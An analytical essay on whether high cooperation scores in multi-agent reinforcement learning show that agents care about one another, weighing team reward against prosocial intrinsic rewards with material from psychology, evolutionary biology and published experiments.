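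Parents who want their child to be well for the child's sake do care. Evolution may have favoured this desire because it helped their ancestors leave descendants, but the desire is still for the child's welfare. Behaviour alone would not show that a parent has this desire. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of mother bears that risk their lives for their cubs, which people may call altruism without implying that the bears act for the cubs' sake.

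Parental concern can also extend to strangers. Batson and colleagues (2005) asked undergraduate women to read about a volunteer helping "Kayla", who had a badly broken leg. Depending on the version, Kayla was a fellow student, a small child, an adult dog or a puppy. The readers rated the student as most similar to themselves but felt least concern for her. On a scale from 1 to 7, their concern was 4.25 for the student, 4.84 for the puppy, 5.22 for the dog and 5.42 for the child. Batson takes this as support for his view that concern for strangers grew out of the care parents give their young.

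Suppose an agent is trained at *w* = 1 with a single partner, then training stops and a stranger replaces the partner. If the agent continues to pass food, it may have a general concern for others, or it may have a routine triggered by anything in the partner's position. If it stops, perhaps it never cared, or cared only about its old partner, much as parents care more for their own child than for other people's. It may also fail to recognise the stranger as something that needs food. We cannot tell whether the agent meets the definition until we know what it was responding to. If training continues with the stranger's payoff in the reward, the agent is again rewarded for helping.

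A designer might deduct a point whenever a hungry partner is in the agent's field of view. The agent can avoid the penalty by feeding the partner or turning away, and training will favour turning away if that is easier. The penalty amounts to personal distress in Batson's sense, and an agent that helps only to end it does not care about the partner. The designer could extend the penalty to any time the partner is hungry, wherever the agent looks. That would probably make the agent more helpful, because turning away would no longer work, but it would not show that the agent had begun to value the partner's welfare.

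### Observable marks of caring

These cases suggest four signs of caring in an agent's behaviour: it keeps helping when it gets no reward for it, responds to what the other needs, helps even when doing so leaves it worse off, and finds new ways to help when the usual one fails. Each is evidence of caring but also has other explanations.

Unlike her colleague, the caring nurse would carry on without pay. *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes experiments in which 18-month-olds crossed a room to pick up a clothespin that an adult had dropped, without reward and even when they had to stop playing with a new toy. But earlier rewards may have taught them to help, and people sometimes repeat out of habit what once paid off. Helpers may also have a motive other than concern. Zhao (2023), in *Imagined We*, cites a study of children who received their share of a joint reward early and still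 carried on until their partner had a share too. Children did this more often than they helped a partner who merely asked for help outside a joint task, which suggests that a sense of commitment played a part. For an artificial agent whose training has stopped, persistence is even weaker evidence of caring, because the agent's policy can't change.

Response to need means adjusting help to what is good for the other. Batson describes research by Mark Sibicky and colleagues in which helping brought a short-term benefit but, for half the participants, also threatened long-term harm. In that half, people led to feel empathic concern helped less, which a simple urge to help would not explain. However, a nurse paid by results would also hold back, and an agent whose reward includes its partner's need has a strong incentive to track that need closely.

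Helping is evidence of caring only if the helper gives something up, which a cleaner on a team reward does not. Effort can be more revealing when a person has a respectable way to avoid it. In an experiment that Batson and Shaw report, people could volunteer to take another person's shocks but first had to pass a test. When the standard was so difficult that most people failed, someone who only wanted to avoid guilt could volunteer and then not try hard. People with low empathy did worse when the standard was difficult than when it was easy, and people with high empathy did better. Refusing to make a large sacrifice doesn't prove indifference, though, as the painful version of the Elaine experiment shows.

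On Batson and Shaw's account, having a goal includes looking for another route when one is blocked. This distinguishes a goal from a routine but doesn't show what the goal is. The nurse who wants her salary will also find another way to treat a patient if her pay depends on it. Failure to find another route is also ambiguous, since most agents in the hidden gift task never learned to pass on the key even though they had nothing to gain by keeping it.

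Even together, the four marks don't show that an agent cares, because an agent that had learned to plan for the highest total score could show all of them. Batson calls a related difficulty the "open set" problem: researchers can never be sure they have considered every plausible motive. *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives an example that his experiments on secret helping did not rule out. Participants who knew that no other person would learn of their choice might still have expected God to punish them for refusing.

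### Inferring a weight from behaviour

Batson and Shaw compare inferring a motive from a single act to solving one equation with two unknowns. For an agent that weighs its partner's payoff, the comparison is almost literal. Suppose that passing food rather than eating it changes the agent's private reward by *a* and its partner's by *b*. The agent's total gain from passing is

*a* + *w b*.

Suppose also that the agent chooses the better action more often the larger the gain, so that the log-odds of passing are β(*a* + *w b*), where β measures how consistently it follows its reward. If β is 2 and we see the agent pass food 88 per cent of the time, the total gain must be about 1. With *b* = 2, all of these agents fit:

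| Private gain from passing (*a*) | Weight on partner (*w*) | Description |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | Gives something up for a partner that counts as much as itself |
| 0 | 0.5 | Loses nothing and gives the partner some weight |
| 1 | 0 | Likes passing food and ignores the partner |
| 3 | −1 | Likes passing food so much that it outweighs ill will |

Observing the agent with a different partner can help separate *a* from *w*, whereas watching it for longer with the same partner will only confirm the figure of 88 per cent. If a hungrier partner gains 4 from the same food and the agent passes 98 per cent of the time, the agent's total gain from passing, *a* + 4*w*, is about 2. Subtracting the first partner's equation from this one gives 2*w* = 1, so *w* = 0.5 and *a* = 0. This works only if we know what each partner gains and if *a*, *w* and β are the same with both.

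Villin and Dimitrakakis extend this idea to games with many states, where the partners' private rewards are also unknown. Their approach is inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. An agent *i* in a group of *n* has the reward

*R*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ + λᵢ/(*n* − 1) × (sum of the others' private rewards),

where λᵢ is its altruism level. In terms of the other-regarding weight, *w* = λ/(*n* − 1). The two are equal for two agents, but in a group of five, λ has to be 4 for a team reward.

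An observer who sees only one group generally cannot recover the private rewards, even knowing every λ. The main theorem covers *n* + 1 agents, each observed in two different groups. The observer can recover every altruism level exactly, and every private reward up to a constant, if and only if each agent's two groups differ enough in how their members behave. Specifically, a matrix built from the probabilities of moving between states in each group must have rank 2|*S*| − 1, where |*S*| is the number of states. In a two-player game, three agents observed in all three pairings are enough if each agent's two pairings meet this condition.

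The theorem rests on strong assumptions. Each agent knows the others' private rewards and has the same altruism level towards everyone. Its private reward depends only on the state and its own action. The agents have finished adapting to one another and play a quantal response equilibrium, in which each chooses better actions more often but not always. The observer knows how consistently they choose the better actions. Villin and Dimitrakakis drop the last two assumptions in a practical method, which estimates the agents' policies from recorded play and looks for rewards under which those policies are nearly optimal.

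They tested the method on randomly generated three-player games with 512 states, using 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, its error in estimating altruism was 0.024 when the recordings covered four groups and 0.352 when they all came from one. A second method, which assumes equilibrium play, did well even with a single group (0.059, against 0.040 with four). It probably helped that the experimenters had generated the recordings using the same assumption. The second method was less reliable in four-player games.

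An experiment in a simulated kitchen shows why the private rewards matter. Three slightly antisocial chefs worked in pairs. One got reward for delivering dishes, one for cooking and one for both. Villin and Dimitrakakis estimated these rewards, then built artificial partners with chosen levels of altruism. When they used their own method, raising the level reliably made the other chef better off in all three pairs. When they used an existing method that had misjudged the chefs' rewards, raising the level did not help the other chef and sometimes did harm. An agent that gives great weight to its partner's good can therefore still be a bad partner if it is wrong about what that good is.

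Villin and Dimitrakakis define altruism, citing Batson among others, as "any behavior that increases another person's welfare", but Batson and Shaw define it by its ultimate goal, not its effect. The difference affects what λ, the weight an agent gives its partner's reward, can show. A parent who cares most about her own child has no single altruism level, so the model doesn't cover her. Pairing an agent with chefs who want different things could in principle distinguish an altruist from an agent that dislikes one particular sight, such as a partner near an empty pot. But an agent whose distress tracked whatever each partner wanted would behave as if it had a positive λ, and so would a nurse whose pay rose with her patients' recovery. For two agents that had learned to play well under a team reward, a perfect method for inferring λ would return 1, the weight the designer set.

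## The argument from team reward, premise by premise

The case for using team reward as a baseline rests on a short argument:

1. Team reward is enough to produce high cooperation scores.
2. It produces them whether or not the agents care about one another.
3. A prosocial intrinsic reward that produces the same score may work in the same way.
4. Therefore the score alone cannot favour value generation over incentive alignment.

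The conclusion is about evidence, so someone can accept it and still believe, on other grounds, that the agents in a particular study care about one another.

Premise 1 holds in many standard games, including all nine in SocialJax, where team reward beat individual reward. It fails in the hidden gift task, where agents had nothing to lose by cooperating but mostly failed to learn how. "Enough" therefore has to mean enough of an incentive to cooperate, in a game where the learning algorithm can find the cooperative policy.

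Premise 2 needs only one clear case of agents that cooperate for a shared reward and are too simple to care. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) provides one. Each of its 64 agents has a different string of six "genes", and they all play prisoner's dilemmas with one another. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by *c* and raises its opponent's by *b*. An agent's reward is its own payoff plus *h* times its opponent's, where *h* is the fraction of genes the two share. *h* is therefore an other-regarding weight that varies by opponent. The agents know which opponent they face but not its genes. They have no memory of earlier rounds and don't look ahead to later ones.

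The agents learned to cooperate when *h* was greater than *c*/*b*. If the benefit is three times the cost, for example, under this rule each agent cooperates with the 41 others that share at least three of its genes and defects against the 7 that share one or none. The 15 that share exactly two fall on the threshold. When the reward did not include the opponent's payoff, all the agents defected. Each agent learns a table of 128 numbers, two for each opponent, which estimate the reward from cooperating and from defecting. It is hard to see how such a table could contain a concern for anyone's welfare.

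Premise 3 is deliberately weak. Anyone who rejects it must hold that the score by itself rules out incentive alignment. That is hard to defend for a reward like Yoshida and Man's, since they found food-sharing only when the Partner's distress affected the Possessor's own well-being, not when the Possessor could merely observe it.

The argument also moves from caring in premise 2 to value generation in the conclusion, which is a different thing. An agent trained on a team reward might come to value its teammates' meals for their own sake. It would then care, but the reward already included those meals, so the value would not be new. Another agent might come to value clean water for its own sake, which would be a new value but not care for anyone. If agents can reach a score without caring at all, they can also reach it without caring in ways that go beyond what the reward specified, which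 is the more demanding kind of caring that the compact generator hypothesis needs.

### What a high score does to the odds

Bayes' rule makes the conclusion more exact. Suppose a study introduces a new prosocial reward, and that before seeing the results a reader considers three hypotheses. The added term may have no useful effect, it may produce cooperation by incentive alignment alone, or the agents may learn a concern that it did not spell out. With invented probabilities, a high score changes the reader's beliefs as follows:

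| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of a high score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No useful effect | 50% | 5% | 6% |
| Incentive alignment alone | 40% | 80% | 75% |
| Value generation | 10% | 80% | 19% |

The probability of value generation has nearly doubled, but only because the result nearly eliminates the first hypothesis. This increase may be why a high score feels like evidence for value generation. Incentive alignment is still four times as probable as value generation, as it was before the study. The likelihood ratio between them, the chance of the result under one hypothesis divided by its chance under the other, is 80/80, or 1.

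A study that compares its agents only with a selfish baseline in effect reports a different ratio, 80/5, or 16. This is strong evidence that the added term has an effect, but a reader who mistook it for the ratio between value generation and incentive alignment would raise the odds of value generation from 1:4 to 4:1.

The two figures of 80 per cent are assumptions that the premises make reasonable but don't prove. If learning a new concern takes more experience than learning to follow an incentive, the chance of a high score under value generation might be only 40 per cent. The ratio would then be 1/2, and a high score would count slightly against value generation. Someone who thinks that agents with a concern of their own cooperate better could argue for a ratio above 1. They would need more evidence than a score higher than that of team reward, because in Clean Up halving the weight on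 others' payoffs was enough to produce one.

When several motivations would earn an agent the same reward, which one it learns depends on what the post *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* calls implicit priors, such as how simple a motivation is to represent or how fast it is to compute. The post is about advanced AI systems, but if the same holds for small networks, these priors probably don't favour caring in a game like Cleanup, because narrow routines are quick to run and adequate when training presents few kinds of situation. More varied training would favour more general motivations, but these need not involve caring about others.

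### Shared interest as a source of caring

One may accept all this and still object that premise 2 should not separate shared interest from care. Perhaps agents come to care about one another because they share an interest.

Evolutionary biology gives this objection real force. According to Hamilton's rule, a behaviour that helps another at a cost to the helper becomes more common when

*rb* > *c*,

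where *c* is the cost to the helper in reproductive success, *b* is the benefit to the recipient, and *r* is here their genetic relatedness rather than a payoff. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so giving up one expected child pays, genetically, if a sibling gains more than two. This is the same inequality as the one Rosseau and colleagues' agents learned to follow, with relatedness as the weight. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested the rule by evolving groups of simulated foraging robots. As *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes the work, robots could push small tokens to a nest alone but needed help with large ones. Unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, while related robots cooperated on the large ones at the expense of their own fitness.

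Relatedness can't explain why people help those who are not kin. In *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Tomasello, Melis and colleagues (2012) propose that early humans came to depend on collaborative foraging to survive, which gave each a direct interest in the well-being of potential partners. They call this the interdependence hypothesis. The underlying formula comes from the biologist Gilbert Roberts, whose 2005 stakeholder model replaces relatedness with a stake *s*, the extent to which the helper's success depends on the other individual. Helping benefits the helper when *sB* > *C*, where *B* is the recipient's gain and *C* is what the helper gives up. If a partner's survival will bring the helper 1.3 more offspring, the helper gains by giving up 1.2 to save her.

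Tomasello and colleagues support the hypothesis with experiments on young children and chimpanzees. Three-year-olds shared resources more equally when they had worked together to get them than when they had worked side by side or not at all. Chimpanzees let others take food just as rarely after working together as in the other conditions. Infants of 14 months already help adults by fetching things or opening doors, and they seem unlikely to be calculating future returns. So shared interest may have given our species its motives to help. If so, dismissing cooperation under a team reward as "only" incentive alignment would be like using shared genes as evidence that parents don't love their children.

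Researchers disagree about the selective setting in which human cooperation evolved. In *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera (2017) discuss a rival account, in which human cooperative skills began with infants soliciting care from several adults, and try to combine it with their own. Even if some account of this kind is right, it describes evolution, while a training run on a team reward is normally meant to model learning within one life.

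Selection works on genes over many generations. Relatedness and stake determine which genes spread, but an animal doesn't need to represent either, and it receives no reward when its niece has offspring. Selection can only favour drives that tended to help the right individuals, and a drive to care for those nearby may have been one of them. Such a drive operates whether or not a particular act of help leads to more offspring. Within its lifetime, the animal then learns from the rewards that its innate drives supply.

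With a team reward, the designer puts the partner's payoff straight into the learning signal. This omits the step that matters for the objection, in which shared interest selects a drive over generations. Rosseau and colleagues do this explicitly when they turn Hamilton's formula into a reward function. Their result confirms that the arithmetic of inclusive fitness can govern learned behaviour, but it doesn't show what sort of drive evolution would have built. A commenter on an essay discussed below, evidently Byrnes, insists on the same distinction. He expects little good from rerunning something like evolution among artificial agents, and thinks it more useful to find out how humans' innate social drives work.

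Evolution under shared interest can also produce helping without anything like caring. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, simulated robots could perceive their surroundings but had no memory. Over 500 generations, robots always paired with clones evolved high rates of helping. Robots with unrelated partners helped less than they would have by accident, because they had evolved to avoid helping.

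In people, too, a stake in someone can produce limited concern. Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, models the value of saving a partner when nobody will ever know. If a partnership brings a net 2 points per round and will last ten more rounds on average, the partner is worth 20 points. Help that raises the partner's chance of surviving the current round from 90 to 100 per cent is then worth 2 points. If there is a 75 per cent chance of finding an equally good replacement, the same help is worth only half a point, even though the partner needs it just as much.

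Barclay also reports experiments, run with Pleasant, in which people played a prisoner's dilemma and could help their partner anonymously between rounds. They would pay to keep a cooperative partner in the game, but they were not especially willing to pay just to raise that partner's earnings. They were also less willing to save a partner when a good alternative was available. This looks more like concern for a useful relationship than for the person in it. However, Barclay suggests that a stake may explain how friends who begin by trading favours come to care deeply about each other and stop keeping track.

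The objection therefore shows that shared interest can lead to caring, at least through evolution and perhaps also in a long friendship. Premise 2 is compatible with that, because it would be false only if cooperation under a shared reward always came with caring. The lookup tables and the memoryless robots cooperate without caring.

### What training leaves in the agent

A second objection to premise 2 concerns the role of reward in training. A trained policy doesn't normally receive the reward as an input, so saying that an agent cooperates because doing so increases its reward explains how the policy came about, but not what the agent is aiming at, if anything. Turner has argued on these grounds that reward is not in general what a trained agent aims at. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it.

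Suppose a cleaner in Cleanup happens to represent its teammates as eating when the river is clean, and this representation helps trigger the cleaning. Each time the team reward arrives, training strengthens the link between the representation and the cleaning. The agent might come to value its teammates' meals, much as someone who has enjoyed many evenings with friends comes to value the friends rather than the chemistry of enjoyment. If so, team reward could be a good way to produce agents that care, and treating it as an alternative to caring would be a mistake.

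*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer known as gwern disputes Turner's general claim and argues that reward *is* the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Whether it is depends partly on how the agent chooses. Rosseau and colleagues' agents compare two predicted rewards and usually take the larger, so it is natural to say they aim at reward. Turner's description fits better when a network turns what the agent sees directly into actions, as it does for many of the agents in the grid games.

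But if Turner is right about those agents, training strengthens any computation that reliably comes before the reward, and in Cleanup there are many. The cleaner may respond to the colour of dirty water, or to its distance from the bank. It sees only its own surroundings and often can't see the orchard, so the water is a much more dependable cue than its teammates' meals. To come to value those meals, the agent would have to represent them, and the representation would have to affect what it does. This may happen in some runs, but the score would be the same in those runs as in the others. Turner's argument is a good reason not to assume that agents on a team reward are indifferent to one another, but it doesn't help identify from a score which agents are not indifferent.

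Soares (2022), in *Niceness is unnatural*, gives reasons to doubt that capable agents would take this route. Kindness helped our ancestors leave more descendants, presumably because it made alliances easier to form. Soares observes that adopting some of another's values is only one way to make alliances easier. An agent could instead build a record of honesty, make its reasoning easy for others to inspect, or merge with its allies. Even minds that do adopt one another's goals could differ in how much they adopt, how long their patience lasts and which kinds of cheating they notice. Human empathy may also depend on people happening to model others with the same machinery they use to model themselves, so that imagining someone else's pain can easily set off their own. An artificial agent built differently could face the same incentives and never develop anything like empathy.

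Soares adds that kindness might not survive reflection. An agent that is kind to the particular people it deals with may think about game theory in the abstract, conclude that calculation would serve the same purpose, and remove the kindness. It would then cooperate wherever it benefited from doing so. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time is not necessarily 95 per cent nice, because it could be acting that way for many different reasons. A cooperation score of 95 per cent likewise does not show why an agent cooperated.

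Much of this is conjecture, as readers said in the comments on *Niceness is unnatural*. One commenter, who had reviewed much of the work on the theory of value formation that Turner helped develop, agreed that rerunning our ancestors' selection pressures would be hopeless, but thought designers could copy the relevant mechanisms without copying their history. They also thought that an agent that already valued altruism, and approved of valuing it, would try to avoid reasoning it away. Another commenter preferred "contingent" to "unnatural" because kindness is common in nature.

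Premise 2 requires only that cooperation without caring be possible, so it doesn't depend on who is right about how often caring develops. Rosseau and colleagues' tables show that very simple agents can cooperate without caring. Soares describes how highly capable agents could do so too, and that part of his case is much more secure than his prediction that kindness will usually fail to develop.

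### Does the argument prove too much?

Human caring also depends on some kind of reward. *The pursuit of happiness* (2025) cites several studies in which altruistic acts activated the brain's reward system, and describes prosocial behaviour as inherently rewarding. An innate drive that makes a baby's smile pleasant or its crying unpleasant is, in effect, a prosocial intrinsic reward. If premise 3 allows us to attribute an agent's helpfulness to its reward, it seems to allow the same for every parent and friend. The argument would then rule out human caring too, so it must contain a mistake.

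This objection defeats a cruder argument, that cooperation which comes from a reward cannot be caring. Defenders of premise 3 should not make that argument, because every concern has some cause, and a cause in the reward system is no worse than any other. However, activity in the reward system does not show that a person cares. *The pursuit of happiness* itself notes that the same system responds when people punish someone or watch a person they envy fail.

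Premise 3 is about what a score can show, and it remains acceptable when applied to people. A record of how often someone contributed to a common fund would not show whether they cared about the other contributors, because they might have contributed to protect their reputation. Psychologists take this for granted, which is why Batson's group varied how easily students could walk away from Elaine rather than only counting how many offered to help her. Our belief that people care rests on evidence of that sort and on what we know of our own motives, so we can keep it without treating the record alone as evidence of caring.

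The two kinds of reward also differ in what they contain. The innate rewards in the compact generator hypothesis respond to crude signals, such as faces and cries, yet adults worry about people they will never see and about animals that look nothing like a baby. A team reward leaves no such gap for learning to close, because its formula already includes the teammates' payoffs. An agent that came to value exactly those payoffs might care as truly as a parent does, but its training would still explain very little about how a parent's concern grows beyond its starting point.

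### Whose claim is it?

Most researchers who report cooperation scores could reasonably reply that none of this applies to them, because they want agents that solve social dilemmas and claim nothing about how people acquire values. For example, *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) borrows Hamilton's inequality from biology but redefines fitness as productivity, the rate at which an agent completes tasks, and aims to raise the total for a team of machines. Incentive alignment is the goal there, so it would be odd to fault the study for not ruling it out. Rosseau and colleagues have a larger ambition, to start a kind of arms race that produces ever more socially intelligent agents, but that is also a claim about ability.

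*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) draws lessons for AI alignment and separates an agent's ability to predict what a partner will do from the value it places on the partner's welfare. It warns that neither understanding others nor valuing them positively in all circumstances makes an agent aligned. However, the designers built that value into the agents, so the agents' cooperation is not evidence that they generated it themselves.

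The argument is therefore aimed at a use that people may make of these results, and some do intend that use. In the discussion of Soares's essay, one commenter called the question of whether agents reliably develop niceness in suitable environments a cornerstone of several research programmes, and wanted to settle it by experiment. An experiment could well help, but if it measured niceness by the collective return, agents trained on a team reward would pass. Their score would reflect the reward they earned and wouldn't answer the commenter's question about what they had come to value.

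Engineers can ignore the difference only while conditions stay the same. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* notes that motivations that produce nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different behaviour once an AI is in use. A team whose members cooperate by routine may work well until a new member arrives or the payoffs change.

### The argument that survives

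These objections leave the conclusion standing but require more careful premises. The original wording could suggest that reward and caring exclude each other, or that every cooperation study claims to have produced caring. A version without those faults applies to one study at a time:

1. In this game, agents can reach a high score on a team reward without caring about one another.
2. The study's prosocial reward also pays its agents when others do well, and they reach a similar score.
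3. Nobody has given a good reason to think such a score more likely if the agents learned a concern beyond what their reward specified than if they learned only to do what it paid for.
4. The score therefore leaves the odds between those two explanations roughly where they were.

The third premise is the one a particular study can overturn, by supplying the missing reason or by reporting another observation that is more likely under one explanation than the other.

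## Prosocial intrinsic rewards compared with team reward

How far this argument applies to a study depends on how much of the other agents' payoffs the reward already includes and which other rewards the experimenters tried. Published designs differ widely on both. Most include the other agents' payoffs in some form, even when the reward is described in terms of guilt, fairness or empathy.

### Guilt and envy

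Economists have a formula for people's dislike of unequal outcomes, and in 2018 Hughes and colleagues turned it into a reward for learning agents. In a group of *N*, agent *i* learns from

*u*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − α/(*N* − 1) × (total amount by which others are ahead of it) − β/(*N* − 1) × (total amount by which it is ahead of others).

The paper likens the α term to envy and the β term to guilt. Its strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

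With five agents, this guilt term can put a lot of weight on what other agents eat, as long as those agents are behind, even though its coefficient is small. An agent that is ahead of everyone loses 0.0125 at each step for each point of its lead over any one of them. Because agents rarely eat at the same moment, the formula compares running scores, to which each apple adds a point that then gradually fades. If the score keeps 97.5 per cent of its value from one step to the next, a single apple adds 40 to it, summed over all later steps. For an agent that stayed ahead throughout, guilt of 0.05 per unit (0.0125 for each of the other four) would come to 2 points, so it would lose a net point by eating one more apple. It would gain half a point whenever one of the others ate. Discounting makes these figures smaller but doesn't change their signs.

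Envy has the opposite effect. An envious agent loses 1.25 points of reward for each point by which another agent leads it. If it fines a distant leader 50 points, its penalty falls by 62.5 points on that step alone, far more than it loses by imposing the fine.

Hughes and colleagues tested the guilt and envy terms separately. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents learned to have two members clean consistently, while envy did not help. In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement, but a single envious agent could make the whole group harvest sustainably by fining agents that ate too much. The fines used up a large part of what the group gained. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) lists final group scores of 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest for inequity-averse agents, against 89 and 485 for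 selfish ones.

The envious agent in Harvest has an added reward term that gives other agents' payoffs a negative weight whenever they are ahead, yet the group's score rose. A higher collective return therefore doesn't even show that agents' rewards increase when others do well.

Hughes and colleagues included a selfish baseline and varied how many agents in a group were inequity-averse. In their most informative ablation, agents received the same kind of added reward but later, and the benefit disappeared. This suggests that much of the effect comes from timing. They describe inequity aversion as an "early warning system", which penalises an agent soon after it overeats instead of much later, when the apples run out. In the hidden gift task, too, agents began to cooperate once they could connect their actions with the consequences.

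The paper has no team-reward arm. It cites earlier work for its claim that simply optimising the group's reward is ineffective because of lazy agents. But to verify that Cleanup is a social dilemma, Hughes and colleagues needed agents that would reliably clean, so they added a small group reward to encourage cleaning. Guo and colleagues' results for Clean Up also count against the claim.

### A preferred division of rewards

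In 2020, *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* took a measure from social psychology called social value orientation. It expresses the division of rewards in a group as an angle,

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward).

The angle is 0° if only the agent itself earns anything, 45° if it earns as much as the others do on average, and 90° if only the others earn. Each agent has a target angle and learns from

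*u*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *k* × |θ_target − θ|,

where *k* sets how much the target matters.

This reward depends on other agents' payoffs only through their ratio to the agent's own. An agent with a target of 45° incurs no penalty whether everyone has one apple or everyone has a hundred, so its social term favours an even division but not a large total.

The experimenters trained populations of 30 agents, five of which played together at a time. In some populations all agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around a mean. HarvestPatch is a version of Harvest in which the apples grow in separate patches. These are some of the mean group returns:

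| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | −10 |
| All 45° | 666 | 1 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 564 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 6 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

The 45° agents earned almost nothing in Cleanup, which might be expected because equal shares satisfy their social term even when the shares are very small. When all agents had a target of 90°, most worked for the benefit of others and a few ended up with the apples. Equality in these populations was only 0.29 in HarvestPatch and 0.41 in Cleanup, compared with 0.76 and 0.87 in the mixed populations with a mean of 75°.

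The paper attributes the success of the mixed populations to their diversity. But the uniform populations had targets of 0°, 45° and 90°, while the mixed ones had mean targets from 15° to 75°. No uniform population had a target of 75°, so the best result in Cleanup may be partly due to a less extreme average as well as to diversity. At 45°, the only mean tested in both kinds of population, the mixed populations did slightly better in both games, but the differences were small compared with the variation between populations.

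The agents at both ends of the scale differ from the baselines they resemble. The paper calls the 0° agents selfish, but under the formula as written they lose reward when others earn, which gives them a mild interest in others having nothing. The paper compares the 90° agents to earlier work on strong reward sharing, but these agents lose reward when their own earnings rise relative to the others', whereas a team reward is the same whoever eats the apple.

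The experimenters also looked at individual behaviour in one successful mixed population per game. Agents with higher targets cleaned more of the river and more often set off to clean while they could still see apples. In HarvestPatch, they were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents. This is good evidence that the targets influenced behaviour. Incentive alignment also predicts these differences, since a higher target makes such behaviour more rewarding.

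### Altruism and fairness against a team reward

The study by Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, does include a team reward. The paper went online only in July 2026, though it has the format of a 2022 conference paper. For two agents, its reward is

*u* = (*a R*_self^ρ + (1 − *a*) *R*_other^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where the *R*s are the two agents' returns over the rest of the episode. The parameter *a* is the share of the weight that an agent puts on itself, and a lower ρ means more concern for fairness. At ρ = 1 there is no such concern and the formula is a weighted sum. If *a* is also 1/2, that sum is the average of the two returns, so a team reward is a special case of the formula.

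Wei and colleagues chose *a* = 0.3 for their main experiments. Without the fairness part, each agent would count its partner's return more than twice as much as its own, which is more weight than a team reward gives it. In Cleanup they set ρ to 0.2. With 200 points to divide, an agent's utility is then 100 when both get the same, about 111 when it gets 50 and its partner gets 150, 34 when its partner gets everything, and less than 1 when the agent gets everything.

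Each method had ten training runs with pairs of agents in a difficult version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam failed half the time. The comparison in Harvest apparently used a single random seed.

| Reward | Points per step, Cleanup | Cleaning actions per step, Cleanup | Equality, Cleanup | Points per step, Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Team reward | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
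| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

The new reward clearly beats a team reward in Cleanup, but this may not be evidence of a concern that goes beyond a shared reward, because the team-reward pairs cleaned almost as much. In all ten of their runs, one agent cleaned while the other ate, as in the selfish pairs. With the new reward, both agents cleaned in nine runs out of ten, and they got about 60 per cent more apples for the same amount of cleaning.

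Team-reward agents also had an incentive to share the work. Their reward is the average payoff, which would have been 72 per cent higher if they had copied the more successful pairs. They still settled on a worse routine, which the fairness term seems to have helped the other pairs avoid. Wei and colleagues' tests of the two parameters support this. Putting more weight on the partner led to more cleaning, while more concern for fairness had little effect on the amount of cleaning but divided it more evenly.

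### Sharing food to reduce a common drive

Yoshida and Man base reward on bodily needs instead of points. An agent's drive measures how far its body is from a healthy state, and its reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next, multiplied by a constant. In the food-sharing task, the drive is about 0.05 when the agent is fed and 3.00 when it is hungry. These are the negative logarithms of 0.95 and 0.05, the desirability values that the designers assigned to the two states. An agent gains 2.95 when it eats while hungry and loses the same amount when it becomes hungry.

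Yoshida and Man compared four conditions, which separate knowing about the Partner's hunger from being affected by it:

| | Drive is *D*_self | Drive is *D*_self + 0.5 *D*_partner |
|---|---|---|
| Possessor cannot see the Partner's energy | "none" | "affective" |
| Possessor can see it | "cognitive" | "full" |

As noted earlier, only the Possessors in the right-hand column kept the Partner fed.

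A short calculation shows why. Suppose the Possessor is fed and the Partner is hungry, and let *w* be the weight on the Partner's drive. If the Possessor eats, it stays fed and the Partner stays hungry, so the combined drive after one step is

0.05 + 3.00*w*.

If it passes the food, the Partner is fed, but the Possessor has a 0.1 chance of becoming hungry. The expected combined drive is then

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.00 + 0.05*w* = 0.345 + 0.05*w*.

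Passing is better when 2.95*w* > 0.295, or *w* > 0.1. The threshold equals the chance of becoming hungry because passing gives the Partner a certain gain of 2.95 and the Possessor a one-in-ten risk of losing the same amount.

The same calculation for the other combinations gives:

| Possessor | Partner | Passing is better when |
|---|---|---|
| Fed | Hungry | *w* > 0.1 |
| Fed | Fed | *w* > 1 |
| Hungry | Hungry | *w* > 1 |
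| Hungry | Fed | *w* > 10 |

A Possessor that sees the Partner's energy and considers only the next step therefore has the same best policy at every weight between 0.1 and 1. It passes food when it is fed and the Partner is hungry, and eats otherwise. A team reward (*w* = 1) differs only in making the two middle cases ties. Yoshida and Man tested only one positive weight, 0.5, but a run at 1 would probably have looked much the same. An agent that looks further ahead passes food at even lower weights. One meal keeps the Partner fed for ten steps on average, so always eating stops being the best policy at a weight of about 0.01.

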